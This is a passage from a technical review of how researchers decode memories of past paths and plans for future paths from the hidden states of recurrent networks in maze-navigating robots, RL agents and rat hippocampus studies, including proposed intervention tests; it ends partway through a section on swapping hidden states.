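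### The wrong variable or the wrong place

Recordings from one part of a task can miss a memory that appears in another part. Ainge, van der Meer and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring the role of context-dependent hippocampal activity in spatial alternation behavior*, tested whether rats need the hippocampus to alternate in a T-maze. Complete hippocampal lesions did not impair alternation when there was no delay between laps, but with a delay of 2 or 10 seconds the lesioned rats did significantly worse than healthy controls. The delayed version therefore depends on the hippocampus, but in that version splitter cells were active during the delay and almost absent from the stem. Recordings from the stem alone would have resembled the robot's, with almost no sign of the memory that the task needs.

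Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus carries the information across the delay and then sets up a policy elsewhere, perhaps in the striatum or the prefrontal cortex, as the rat starts up the stem. If so, disrupting the hippocampus during the delay should cause errors, but disrupting it while the rat is on the stem should not, and the other region should show the reverse pattern. Alternatively, a different part of the hippocampus with a longer memory may still distinguish the paths on the stem. Training may also matter. In another study, 58% of cells on the stem were splitters after a delay, but those rats had learned both versions of the task, whereas Ainge and colleagues used a separate group for each version.

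Zou and colleagues recorded all 50 recurrent units in the robot's network, and nothing else in the network carries information from one step to the next. If these units hold information about the last arm when the robot reaches the next junction, they must also have held it on the return corridor. Duvelle and colleagues describe the temporal context model, in which the brain keeps a fading record of recent events. The model predicts that activity on a T-maze stem differs most at the base, just after the rat has come from one side or the other, and less towards the junction. In the robot's maze, a fading record of the last arm would be clearer on the return corridor than at any later point on the lap.

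More plausibly, the decoder targeted the wrong variable. On the return corridors, it was tested only on the last arm visited, but a robot may need only the side it came from, or older information, such as which arm it visited two laps ago.

The return corridors are no use for testing whether the agent remembers the side, because each corridor belongs to one side and they probably look different on camera. The central corridor is better, since all four paths share it. One could decode the last side, the last arm, the set of visited arms and the lap number there, each time comparing laps with the same next arm. Zou and colleagues already have recordings from this corridor, so a first attempt would need no new simulation.

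### A memory turned into a plan

A network can act on an event later without storing the event itself. When the event occurs, the network can compute how it affects future actions and store only that. If two pasts call for the same actions whatever the agent observes next, the same hidden state can represent both, and no decoder could then distinguish them from that state.

A fixed route can greatly reduce what a robot has to remember. At the start of a lap, a robot that never repeats any of the four arms could have any of 41 histories, if we count every order of visits (one before the first lap, four after one arm, 12 after two and 24 after three). If only the set of visited arms matters, there are 15 possibilities. A robot that always takes the same route only needs to distinguish four, one for each next arm.

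In reinforcement learning, the belief is the probability of each possible state of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knows the belief can forget the rest of its history and still act optimally. In symbols,

Q(history, action) = Q(belief, action)

where Q is the most future reward the agent can expect after taking the action. In the triple T-maze, the belief would include which arms still hold a reward, but not the order in which the robot had visited the others.

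In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether trained networks keep this kind of summary. They trained recurrent networks to estimate Q in T-mazes and in a navigation task called Mountain Hike, and measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief during training. This mutual information rose for variables that mattered to the best policy and fell for variables that didn't. Training can therefore remove information about the past that the agent doesn't need.

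Ehrlich and Murray (2019), in *Unifying Neural Delay Representations in Cognitive Tasks*, studied a task in which the past matters but a readout can still miss it. The network receives a rule and a first cue, A, which is 0 or 1. After a delay, it receives a second cue, B, and has to apply the rule to both cues. During the delay, it could store either cue A or a contingency, which is Ehrlich and Murray's term for the correct response to each possible cue B.

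| Rule | Cue A | Response if cue B is 0 | Response if cue B is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows have opposite values of cue A but the same contingency, [0,1]. A network that stores only contingencies would be in the same state for both rows.

Whether a decoder finds a retrospective code can depend solely on which trials are analyzed. Ehrlich and Murray used ten rules, eight of which require cue A. Across all ten, each of the four contingencies follows a cue A of 0 exactly as often as a cue A of 1. If the rules were equally frequent, a decoder for cue A would therefore score 50% on a network that stored only the contingency, even though the network could not do the task without having used cue A. The same decoder would score 100% on trials with the rule MEM, which requires the network to repeat cue A, because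 the contingency is then [0,0] after a 0 and [1,1] after a 1.

The trained network behaved like this. Its activity during the delay clustered by contingency better than by cue, rule or action. The evidence from people is less direct. Volunteers responded fastest when cue A had already settled the answer, which happened after a 1 under the OR rule and after a 0 under the AND rule, as we would expect if they had worked out their options in advance.

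A network may also lose information about the past once it has used it. In *Training recurrent neural networks with sparse, delayed rewards for flexible decision tasks*, Miconi (2015) trained networks of 200 units to report whether two stimuli, separated by a delay, were the same or different. A classifier could identify both stimuli until the response was due. Its accuracy for the stimuli then dropped sharply, while the response became very easy to decode.

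But networks often keep information they no longer need. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) trained 30 networks to remember two colours until a cue showed which one to report. After the cue, linear decoders could still distinguish the colours of the uncued item with 98% accuracy. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) likewise found that networks trained on several tasks encoded both relevant and irrelevant properties of objects. Keeping unneeded information may be easier over short delays, though. The delay before the cue in Piwek and colleagues' experiment was seven steps, while one of the robot's laps takes about 875.

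If the robot never made a mistake in the maze, a plan for its whole remaining route would contain some information about which arm it had just visited, because the plan would include exactly the arms it hadn't visited yet. For example, when the robot is in the left return corridor after its first visit to that side, one of the side's two arms is left, so it must have just come from the other. After the second visit, neither arm is left, and the robot can forget which it visited last. A decoder that was always right after first visits and guessed after second visits would score 75%, well above the 47% and 55% that Zou and colleagues found.

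The evolved robots did make mistakes, and a plan that covered only the next lap could leave out more information about the past path. Two robots tended to go to arm 1 after both arm 3 and arm 4, so such a plan would be the same on the right-hand return corridor after either arm.

Decoding the next arm on the return corridors, which Zou and colleagues did not try, could show whether the robot had converted its memory of the last arm into a plan for the next one. It probably had if the hidden state predicts the next arm among laps with the same last arm, but does not predict the last arm among laps with the same next arm. A stronger test would be to evolve robots in a version of the maze where they learn the rule for choosing the next arm only at the junction, so they cannot plan in advance. If the last arm could then be decoded on the return corridors, this would suggest that planning was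 the reason it could not be decoded in the original robots.

### A code that changes over time

A network can hold the same information at every step but represent it with a different pattern of activity each time. Let d(t) be the difference between the average hidden state t steps after leaving arm 1 and the average t steps after leaving arm 2. A decoder fitted at one step can use d(t) for that step. A decoder built from averages over T steps can use only

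D = (1/T) Σ_t d(t)

If d(t) points one way at some steps and the opposite way at others, D can be zero even though the two arms are easy to distinguish at every step.

Cross-temporal decoding can detect a code that changes over time. The researcher trains a decoder at time i and tests it on separate laps at time j, for every pair of times, to get a table of accuracies. A stable code gives high accuracy throughout the table, while a changing code gives high accuracy only along the diagonal, where i and j are the same or close together.

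The code in Miconi's networks changed during each trial. Trials lasted 1,100 milliseconds, and a decoder trained and tested at the same time point could identify the first stimulus for roughly the first 800. But a decoder trained during the first stimulus was at chance when tested during the second, and vice versa. The code for the response seemed to reverse, since decoders trained on the response period tended to predict the wrong response when tested during the second stimulus. Averaging cancels a signal that reverses in this way. The code stabilized just before the response was due, and one decoder worked for the whole response period even though individual units kept fluctuating.

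Zou and colleagues averaged activity over the steps the robot spent in each bin, so a code that changed gradually from one bin to the next would have survived. If we take a lap around half of the maze to be about 4 m, the robot spent roughly 20 steps in each 10 cm of corridor. For a difference d(t) that keeps its length but makes a full rotation every P steps, the fraction that survives averaging over T steps is

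|sin(πT/P)| / (T sin(π/P))

Averaging within a bin removes only fast changes. With T = 20, the average keeps 94% of the amplitude of a signal that rotates once every 100 steps, 64% for one that rotates every 40 steps, and none for one that rotates every 20 steps.

Slower changes can still cancel when the researcher averages over trials. Suppose the pattern depends on the time since the robot left the arm, and the robot reaches a given bin earlier on some trials than others. If its arrival times have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of δ steps, averaging over many trials multiplies the difference by

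exp(−(2πδ/P)²/2)

With δ = 50 steps (about three seconds), a rotation every 200 steps retains 29% of its strength, and one every 100 steps retains less than 1%.

The pattern might also change from lap to lap. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* also examined an N-back task, in which a network sees a series of objects and compares each one with the object N places earlier. The networks stored objects in separate subspaces according to when they appeared. If the robot's network did something similar, "the last arm was arm 1" could have one pattern on lap 1 and another on lap 3. Zou and colleagues do not mention separating the laps, so their templates may have mixed the two patterns.

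Some networks store memories in oscillations. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained networks kept memories in stable states, in repeating cycles of activity, or in a mixture of the two. Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, studied networks that used the phase of such a cycle, meaning how far through it the activity was. In the trained networks of *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, the phase of some units depended on an item's place in a sequence. Reading a phase code requires a reference, such as the phase at which the trial started. Without one, averaging over trials that start at different phases would erase the information.

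One could test for a changing code in the robot by aligning the laps at the moment the robot leaves the arm and training a separate decoder for each step and lap number. A changing code would be indicated if each decoder were accurate at the step and lap number it was trained on but inaccurate at others. The camera view also changes along the corridor, which could shift the activity enough to make a decoder fail at later steps even if the code for the last arm stayed the same. Subtracting the average activity at each position, weighting both arms equally, would remove most of that effect.

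### Memory outside unit activity

So far, "hidden state" has meant the list of unit activities. Some networks also carry other variables from step to step, and a decoder that receives only the activities cannot use them.

Connections with short-term plasticity are one example. Their strength changes briefly with use, so unit i receives the input

Σ_j W_ji a_j(t) R_j(t−1)

where a_j(t) depends on how active unit j has recently been. Suppose all the units are now silent, but a_j is 1.5 after the left arm and 1 after the right. The activities are zero in both cases, and a decoder can only guess. If the same burst of input then activates unit j, its effect on the other units will be 50% larger after the left arm, and the memory will become visible again. Neuroscientists call this activity-silent memory.

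*‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) describes a recording experiment that fits the idea that synapses can store a memory. The subject had to remember a location and, partway through the delay, also do an attention task. Activity specific to the location almost disappeared during the attention task and came back afterwards, although the location had not been shown again. Other cells could have held the memory in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that synapses stored it.

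In a simulation, we can see everything that remains after activity stops. In *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026) simulated 2,000 neurons whose connections stay active after a neuron fires, for five steps if excitatory and seven if inhibitory. They activated a random 2% of the neurons once, then let the network run without further input. Activity spread and then died out completely. In some runs it never returned, and in others it restarted on its own.

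At the first silent moment of each run, no neuron was active, so the activities could not predict which runs would restart, but the connections could. Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh used the connections' remaining lifetimes to count the excitatory neurons that were due to receive enough input to fire and whose own outgoing connections would be free to activate again. This count ranked a run that restarted above one that did not 98.9% of the time. The memory lasted at most seven steps, and it determined whether activity would return rather than recording a chosen item. The result still shows that a network's state can determine what it does next even when no neuron is active.

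Networks that have such connections don't always depend on them. *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task* describes earlier work in which trained networks stored memories both in persistent activity and in the strengths of their connections. The networks were more likely to use activity when the task required them to manipulate the information, not just hold it. Wang, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues on similar grounds that silent mechanisms suit passive storage but not working memory as a whole. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without short-term plasticity, and both kinds retained memories despite distractors. Miconi's networks had a changing code even though their connections were fixed during each trial, so a changing code is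 not a sign of silent memory.

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a popular recurrent design, can hide information in a simpler way. Each unit has a cell state c_t as well as an output h_t, and

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

where g_t is new content and the gates f_t, i_t and o_t take values between 0 and 1. They control how much the unit keeps, adds and reveals. If c_t is 3 after one arm and −3 after the other, an open output gate (o_t = 1) gives outputs of about 1 and −1. With o_t = 0.01 the outputs are only 0.01 and −0.01, which a decoder based on raw distances could easily miss. The cell state itself still differs by 6. Similarly, if a network writes to a separate memory store, the researcher has to record what is in the store.

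To check that a recording is complete, the researcher can save the recorded variables partway through a run, load them into a fresh copy of the network, and feed the copy the same inputs. If the copy's later activity differs from the original's, the recording is incomplete. The robot's network should pass this test, because its connections do not change during a trial, it has no cell states or memory store, and its update rule uses nothing from the previous step except the 50 activities.

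| Explanation | Result that would support it | How well it fits the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | On the central corridor, the last side or the set of visited arms is decodable and the last arm is not | Plausible, since some routines need only the side |
| Wrong place | The last arm is decodable elsewhere on the lap but not on the return corridors | Poor, unless the code becomes easier to read later |
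| Plan | On the return corridors, the next arm is decodable among laps with the same last arm, but not the reverse | Possible if the plan covers only the next lap |
| Changing code | Decoders work at the step and lap they were trained on and fail at others | Possible for fast oscillations, or if timing varies between trials |
| Memory outside unit activity | A copy of the network loaded with the recorded activities behaves differently | Ruled out by the update rule |

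### What could last a lap in the robot's network

To avoid revisiting an arm from the first lap on the fourth, the robot's network must keep a trace of the past path for more than two laps. A lap takes about 875 steps, so the trace must last over 1,750 steps. Individual units retain almost nothing, and the update rule gives no unit a connection to itself, so only a loop of at least two units can keep a signal going.

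A trace that gradually fades is unlikely to last a whole lap. A pattern of activity that keeps 99% of its strength at each step has only about 0.015% left after a lap. To keep half its strength, it would have to retain 99.92% at each step. Evolution would have had to set the weights very precisely to achieve this, but its mutations typically changed a weight by 0.06 or more.

A loop that switches between stable states does not need such precision. Take two units that excite each other with a weight of 2. Ignoring other inputs and the 1% carry-over,

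R_1(t) = tanh(2R_2(t−1))

R_2(t) = tanh(2R_1(t−1))

If both units start positive, they settle at about 0.96, and if both start negative, they settle at about −0.96. They stay there until something pushes them out, so the loop could remember one of two arms for any number of laps. But this memory would also show up clearly in a bin average. Even if each template averaged seven trials and the other 48 units were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest their range allows, the nearest-template decoder would still be right about five times in six. If the robots had a steady memory of the last arm, it was probably much weaker than this.

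The same two units can also store a signal that bin averages miss. If one starts positive and the other negative, they swap signs at every step, and each averages close to zero over a bin. A second loop could also alternate, in step with the first after arm 1 and out of step after arm 2. Every unit would average about zero after either arm, so the templates would be almost identical. Only a nonlinear decoder trained on single steps could read this code, by checking whether the signs of the two loops match.

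No one has shown that the robots evolved anything like this. Zou and colleagues describe some units as oscillating, but they base this on activity already averaged by bin, which would hide an alternation this fast. A slower oscillation that was not synchronized with the robot's position seems less contrived, and averaging over trials would remove it.

Sensor input could also erase either kind of code. The 91 inputs reach every unit at every step, and a strong input can push a unit's activity close to 1 or −1, where the unit hardly responds to anything else. At an activity of 0.9, the slope of the tanh function is 0.19, so a small difference that arrives through a weight of 2 shrinks to 38% of its size. After ten such steps, less than a ten-thousandth of the difference would be left, unless other connections amplified it.

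A researcher can measure how long a difference between hidden states lasts without choosing a decoder. The researcher saves one hidden state just after the robot leaves arm 1 and another just after it leaves arm 2, then runs the network from each state on the same recorded sensor readings, from the return corridor to the first junction. Let h_t and h′_t be the two hidden states at step t. If the distance ‖h_t − h′_t‖ shrinks to zero before the junction, whichever recording the researcher uses, then the hidden state at the junction holds no information in any format about which arm the robot left.

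If the distance does not shrink, the network may be retaining information about the arm, or it may be so sensitive that any small difference persists or grows. Miconi deliberately set up his networks close to this chaotic regime. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can repeat the test with pairs of states saved after the same arm on different laps. If the network retains information about the arm, states from different arms should stay further apart than states from the same arm. How h_t − h′_t changes along the corridor would then also show whether the code for the arm is steady or changing.

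## Trained agents in which past and future were both decoded

Researchers could decode the next path of the robot in the triple T-maze, but not its past path. When researchers looked for both in other trained agents, they usually found both, or found the past easier to decode than the future. But those agents had different training objectives and memory needs, and the studies decoded different variables. Some of the decodable futures may not have required a plan.

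### Position decoded in both directions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a game on a 96-by-96 grid. To survive, an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It sees only the 9-by-11 block of squares around it. Food patches run down as the agent eats and recover slowly, so the agent has to leave them and come back later. Every episode uses a new arena. The agent's network had 512 gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTM units, and was trained for 3 billion steps. Agents without recurrence often got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

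Across 7,978 decisions about which known food patch to revisit, five recurrent agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more food.

Training did not rely on reward alone. The network also had to report its current position relative to its starting point, and training minimised the average of

‖p̂_t − p_t‖²

where p̂_t is the reported position and p_t the true one. This auxiliary loss had a small weight of 0.025 in the total.

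To test memory and planning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate regularised linear decoder for each interval Δ. Each decoder predicted the east-west and north-south displacement between the agent's position now and its position Δ steps earlier or later:

predicted displacement = A h_t + b

The decoders beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. The agents ate about every 95 steps, so the upper end of this range is roughly the time between meals. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without the auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance for both past and future.

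In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the future decoding a strong indicator of planning. They add that an agent needs memory to survive in ForageWorld, while planning is only an advantage.

### How much of the future follows from the present

The baseline in ForageWorld is the agent's average displacement, which is presumably the error from guessing that the agent stays where it is. To beat it, a decoder needs some information about which way the agent will go. That information could come from a plan, but it could also come from the agent's current movement or position.

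Suppose an agent has no goal, but its velocity at each step has a correlation ρ with its velocity at the step before. If its velocity now is v, its expected displacement over the next Δ steps is

v(ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^Δ)

With ρ = 0.95, this guess's typical error is 13% below the baseline at 50 steps and 6% below it at 100. Smooth movement alone could therefore produce above-chance decoding at the intervals in the study.

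Current position helps for a different reason. An agent near the east wall will probably be further west later, and it was probably further west earlier. If the agent's positions have the same spread throughout an episode, and positions Δ steps apart have a correlation c, the best linear guess from the current position has a typical error of

√((1 + c)/2)

times the baseline. This is 13% below the baseline for c = 0.5 and 29% below it for c = 0. The formula is the same for the past and the future, so a network that stored only its current position would appear to have both codes. The auxiliary loss trained the network to store exactly that.

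The agents without the auxiliary loss moved around in much the same way as the others, so their movement should have been about as predictable, yet their future positions could not be decoded. Smooth movement alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and current position is a better one.

The decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, but the overlap shrank at longer intervals. This suggests that the network stored more than its current position, since otherwise both decoders should have had the same weights at every interval. However, weights are harder to estimate when positions are harder to predict, so this is weak evidence for a separate code for the future.

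A stricter baseline would be a second decoder that knows the agent's current position and its last few moves. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, made a similar comparison with simulated fruit flies. Every tenth of a second, a network with a 256-unit LSTM chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. Kutscher and colleagues trained the flies with 20 different intrinsic objectives, such as seeking novelty, and no external reward. They then tested the flies in the dark on a virtual ball.

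One decoder predicted the direction of each turn from network activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and another predicted it from the fly's average forward and turning speeds in the same window. For agents trained with an objective called DIAYN, the network decoder was 82.1% accurate and the movement decoder 74.7%, where chance is 50%. For real flies, accuracy was 66.5% from brain activity and 60.5% from movement. Average speeds alone could account for about three quarters of the network decoder's advantage over chance in the DIAYN agents.

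The remaining 7 points may not reflect a plan either. DIAYN gives the network an extra input, called a skill, and rewards it for making its skills easy to tell apart. In the tests, each skill stayed fixed for 30 minutes, and some skills turned mostly left and others mostly right. If the decoder pooled these runs, a hidden state that only identified the skill could predict turns at any distance. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the state may encode an ongoing strategy. Decoding turns separately for each skill would test this.

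Slowly changing variables also complicate the results of Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained a 64-unit LSTM to fly a simulated drone to a destination among up to ten other aircraft. The drone could see where its destination was for five steps, then could not for the next 40, in a repeating cycle. A network without memory succeeded on about 10% of flights, even with only three other aircraft.

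Conrad and colleagues fitted linear decoders on 250 flights and tested them on 250 others, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The decoders scored 0.91 for the drone's next action. For the drone's position and its distance from the nearest aircraft, they scored 0.72 to 0.84 when decoding values from 10 steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 when decoding values from 30 steps earlier. But the drone moves at most 4.5 m in 30 steps, in a region 20 m across, so its current position already reveals a lot about where it was.

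The distance to the nearest aircraft scored 0.72 for the present, 0.70 for 10 steps ahead and 0.69 for 30. The decline is surprisingly small, given that the other aircraft change heading at random. Part of the reason may be that, as Conrad and colleagues mention in another analysis, their future targets often collapse towards the present when little of a flight remains.

### A past that is easier to decode than the future

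Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023) found a clear difference between decoding the past and decoding the future. Their agents had to reach a given point in 3D scans of real houses they had never visited. They could not see or feel the walls. At each step, they received only the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, a signal when they were close to the goal, and their previous action. The network was a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer, trained only on a reward for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

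The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, but their path efficiency was only 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. They mostly followed walls, which they could detect only when an attempted move did not change their position as expected.

To find out how far back the agents' memory went, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the network's state at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, by which time an agent had travelled 89 m on average. Imposing a memory limit after training can disrupt a network for other reasons, so they also trained agents with a fixed limit. These did better than agents given the same limit only after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train with, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

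The decoder was a small nonlinear network that predicted the agent's displacement between the current step and k steps earlier or later. Wijmans and colleagues tested it in houses new to both the agent and the decoder. For the baseline, they trained the same kind of decoder on internal states taken from other episodes. For positions 100 steps in the past, the decoder was off by 1.0 m on average and the baseline by 3.2 m. Future positions could be decoded about 10 steps ahead. Beyond that, the decoder's error was about the same as the baseline's in metres and larger relative to the distance moved.

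Wijmans and colleagues trace the long-range errors to episodes in which the agent backtracked. An agent trained to reach the goal quickly would have no reason to enter a dead end it knew about, so it is unlikely to encode one in advance. The limit on the prospective code may therefore have come from the task, because the future path depended on walls that the agent had not yet found.

The baseline shows that the decoder used information specific to the episode, but not that all of it came from memory. The agent receives its position relative to the start at every step. At step 100, its position 100 steps earlier is the start, so a decoder could work out the displacement from the current input alone. The current input is less helpful later in an episode. A decoder trained only on the current observation would show how much this input contributes.

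The decoders were worse at recovering the agent's past positions on detours that looped back on themselves than elsewhere. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one such detour, and the detours averaged 101 steps. Wijmans and colleagues interpret the worse decoding as the agent forgetting the detours. It could partly reflect how decoders behave when information is incomplete, since a decoder that predicts a fairly direct route would also miss detours.

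A memory transplant provided stronger evidence that the network stored useful information about the past. When an agent reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final internal state into a second agent, which they had trained separately to navigate with transplanted memories. The second agent then travelled from the same start to the same goal with a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the original agent.

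Second agents scored about 13 points lower when they started with an empty memory or with the state of an untrained network moved along the same path. The benefit therefore depended on what the first agent had learned to store. The transplant worked equally well for the return journey from goal to start. The second agents skipped detours and sometimes cut through space that the first agent had never visited.

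The transplanted state recorded the past and helped the second agent plan a future path, so the codes for past and future need not be separate. But the second agent had been trained to use that record, much like a decoder trained to output a path. The transplant therefore shows that the state held the information in a usable form. The memory limit is better evidence that the original agent relied on it.

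### A cue easier to decode than the turn it determines

Position changes gradually, but the robot's decoder had to choose between separate paths. The closest recent comparison is a T-maze in *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026). The agent sees a cue for left or right at the start of a ten-step corridor, and the cue then disappears. On the way to the junction, the agent may cross symbols called runes. Invert reverses the correct turn, SkipNext cancels the next rune, and RepeatPrev repeats the last rune that took effect.

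The network combines a 256-unit LSTM with a separate memory of ten slots, and the policy chooses actions from a learned mixture of the LSTM's hidden state and what it reads from the slots. Shchendrigin and colleagues fitted linear decoders to 128 episodes for each of three trained agents, keeping whole episodes for testing. These are the accuracies from the hidden state at the junction, where chance is 0.50:

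| Variable | Invert only | All three runes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cue | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Whether the turn is inverted | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Required turn | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With all three runes, the decoder could read the cue almost perfectly but often missed the turn, even though the agents had learned the task. A likely reason is that the required turn depends on the cue and the inversion together, and a linear decoder cannot combine them if the network stores them separately. The policy has two more layers of 256 units each, which allow it to combine them.

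On successful episodes, decoding accuracy for the required turn rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and from 0.64 to 0.89 when the decoder used the mixture that the policy receives. The policy always chose the correct turn from that mixture on those episodes, so 0.89 reflects the limits of the linear decoder and its small training set. Successful episodes are also a fairer test of a prospective code, because on failures the agent does not take the required turn.

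The size of the improvement is puzzling, though. In a separate test of 300 episodes per agent, the agents succeeded every time on this task. If they did equally well in the decoding episodes, there would have been no failures to remove. Shchendrigin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Shchendrigin and colleagues also ran a conditional test, which the robot study lacked. In a longer maze, the agent passed through 20 corridors of 50 steps, each with a new cue that made the previous one useless. Consecutive cues could be related, so they decoded the previous cue separately for each value of the current one. Accuracy from the hidden state was 0.99, compared with 0.48 when they shuffled the labels, so the network had kept information about the past that it no longer needed.

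The format of this leftover memory changed over time. A decoder for the previous cue fitted in 20-step corridors was close to chance in 50-step corridors, with an accuracy of 0.52, while a newly fitted one reached 0.98. The format of the current cue was much more stable, and a decoder fitted in 20-step corridors still had an accuracy of 0.95 in 50-step corridors.

The robot showed the opposite pattern: its next path was easier to decode than its last arm. The architecture could be part of the reason. The robot's 50 recurrent units drive its wheels through a single layer of weights, so a weighted sum of their activities must differ between left and right turns by the time it turns. In Shchendrigin and colleagues' agents, later layers can separate left from right. Those agents also received the past event as a clean signal a few steps before the junction, while the robot had to recognise each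 arm from camera images and distances and might need to remember it for hundreds of steps.

### Activity that runs ahead of the agent

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (Jude and Hennig, 2020), the position decoded from the network's activity moved even when the agent did not. The network, a 380-unit LSTM, controlled an agent in a T-maze with return arms, where a tone halfway up the stem signalled which side held the reward. It first learned to predict the wall colours it would see next, then learned to find the reward while still predicting them. Afterwards, Jude and Hennig trained a single-layer decoder to predict the agent's next location from the network's activity.

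They then stopped the agent at the junction and kept feeding the network the view from there. When the network had been trained on prediction alone, the decoded position continued along the signalled arm and back to the start. After reward training, the decoded position first went down the signalled arm, then jumped to the other arm, and later jumped back. Neuroscientists had seen similar sweeps in the hippocampus of rats that paused at a junction.

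Networks trained on reward alone showed no such sweep. They could still learn the task perfectly, but took more than twice as many laps. The sweep therefore depended on the prediction objective, and the agent did not need it to choose correctly. The sweep may not have been planning. During training, the view kept changing as the agent moved through the maze, and the network received no direct information about whether the agent was moving, so its activity may simply have continued through a familiar sequence. Jude and Hennig report no accuracy or chance level for the decoder, and they did not decode the past path.

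Another of Jude and Hennig's results may nevertheless reflect the agent's past path. Of the 163 units that were most active at the start location, 59.5% were active there for only one of the two return arms, which they describe as encoding the destination. But the tone came later and was random, so the agent had no information about its destination at the start. The agent also passed this location at the end of each lap, and the units may have been responding to the arm it had just come from.

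### What affects which code appears

| Agent | Past | Future | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForageWorld | Position up to 50–100 steps earlier | Position up to 50–100 steps later | Average displacement |
| Blind navigation | Position 100 steps earlier, to within 1.0 m (baseline 3.2 m) | Position about 10 steps later | States from other episodes |
| Drone | Position and nearest aircraft, 0.55–0.64 at 30 steps | Nearest aircraft, 0.69 at 30 steps | Guessing the average |
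| T-maze with three runes | Initial cue, 0.98 | Required turn, 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Simulated fly (DIAYN) | Not reported | Turn direction 8–15 seconds ahead, 82.1% | 74.7% from movement |
| T-maze with tone | Not reported | Decoded position moves ahead while the agent is paused | None reported |

The training objective can determine whether a code is readable. Without the auxiliary loss, the ForageWorld agents did as well in small arenas and worse only in large ones, but their past positions were no longer decodable. An auxiliary objective is not always necessary, though. The triple T-maze robot's fitness score did not directly favour a readable record of its path, and the blind agents were trained on navigation alone, although they had the advantage of receiving their position at every step.

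An agent's need for memory also affects what can be decoded from its state. Wijmans and colleagues decoded a rough floor plan from a blind agent's final state. It overlapped the true plan by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network. For agents with a depth camera, the trained network did slightly worse than the untrained one on the same measure (40.1% against 42.9%), though it did better on another. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. But the obsolete cues in Shchendrigin and colleagues' maze show that need is not the only factor.

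The choice of decoded variable may matter most when comparing these agents with the robot. Position changes continuously, so a code for the present position also contains information about the recent past and near future. The robot's decoder compared paths at matching places in the same corridor, where present position contains much less information about either. A comparable test in ForageWorld would select moments when the agent crosses the same part of an arena in the same direction, then decode which food patch it visits next and which it visited last.

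## Testing by intervention whether the network uses what is decoded

A decoder can show that the hidden state distinguishes two paths that cross the same spot in the same direction, but not that the agent uses this information to choose its path. To test that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Why decodable information may go unused

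Suppose a robot on the stem of a T-maze picks its turn from a memory of the last arm. The same memory also drives a unit U, which has no influence on the wheels. U's activity predicts the turn perfectly, so a decoder would report a prospective code. But if a researcher holds U at its "left" value, the robot turns as it would have done anyway:

Pr(left turn | do(U = left)) = Pr(left turn)

The "do" means that the researcher sets U instead of just observing it. If the memory drives U and U drives the wheels, setting U to "left" makes the robot turn left. Recordings of ordinary laps would look the same whether U is a plan that selects the next move or an idle copy of it, so no decoder could distinguish the two.

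A plan for a whole path should also affect more than the next movement. If the robot is in the central corridor of the triple T-maze with a plan for arm 1, replacing that plan with one for arm 4 should change the turns at both the first and second junctions, with no further edits. Replacing a signal that only prepares the wheels for a left turn would change the first turn at most.

Inspecting the weights is rarely enough to tell whether a network uses a signal. In the network that Zou and colleagues evolved, the two wheel speeds are weighted sums of 50 hidden activities, so the hidden state can change in at least 48 independent directions without immediately affecting the wheels. Such a change could still affect the robot's path, because the recurrent weights might turn it into a wheel command hundreds of steps later.

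In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as "causally represented" if a simple decoder can predict the agent's future actions from its current state, and if editing the state changes those actions in the way the same decoder predicts.

### Swapping, editing and resetting the hidden state

To swap hidden states, a researcher runs trial A until the robot reaches a chosen point, such as the middle of the central corridor, and pauses the trial. The researcher then finds a moment in trial B when the robot had nearly the same position, heading and speed, loads the 50 activities from that moment into A's robot, lets it drive on, and records the full list of arms it visits. The test needs two controls. Reloading A's own activities should change nothing, and loading activities from a trial with the same past and the same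 next arm shows how much the swap itself disturbs the robot.

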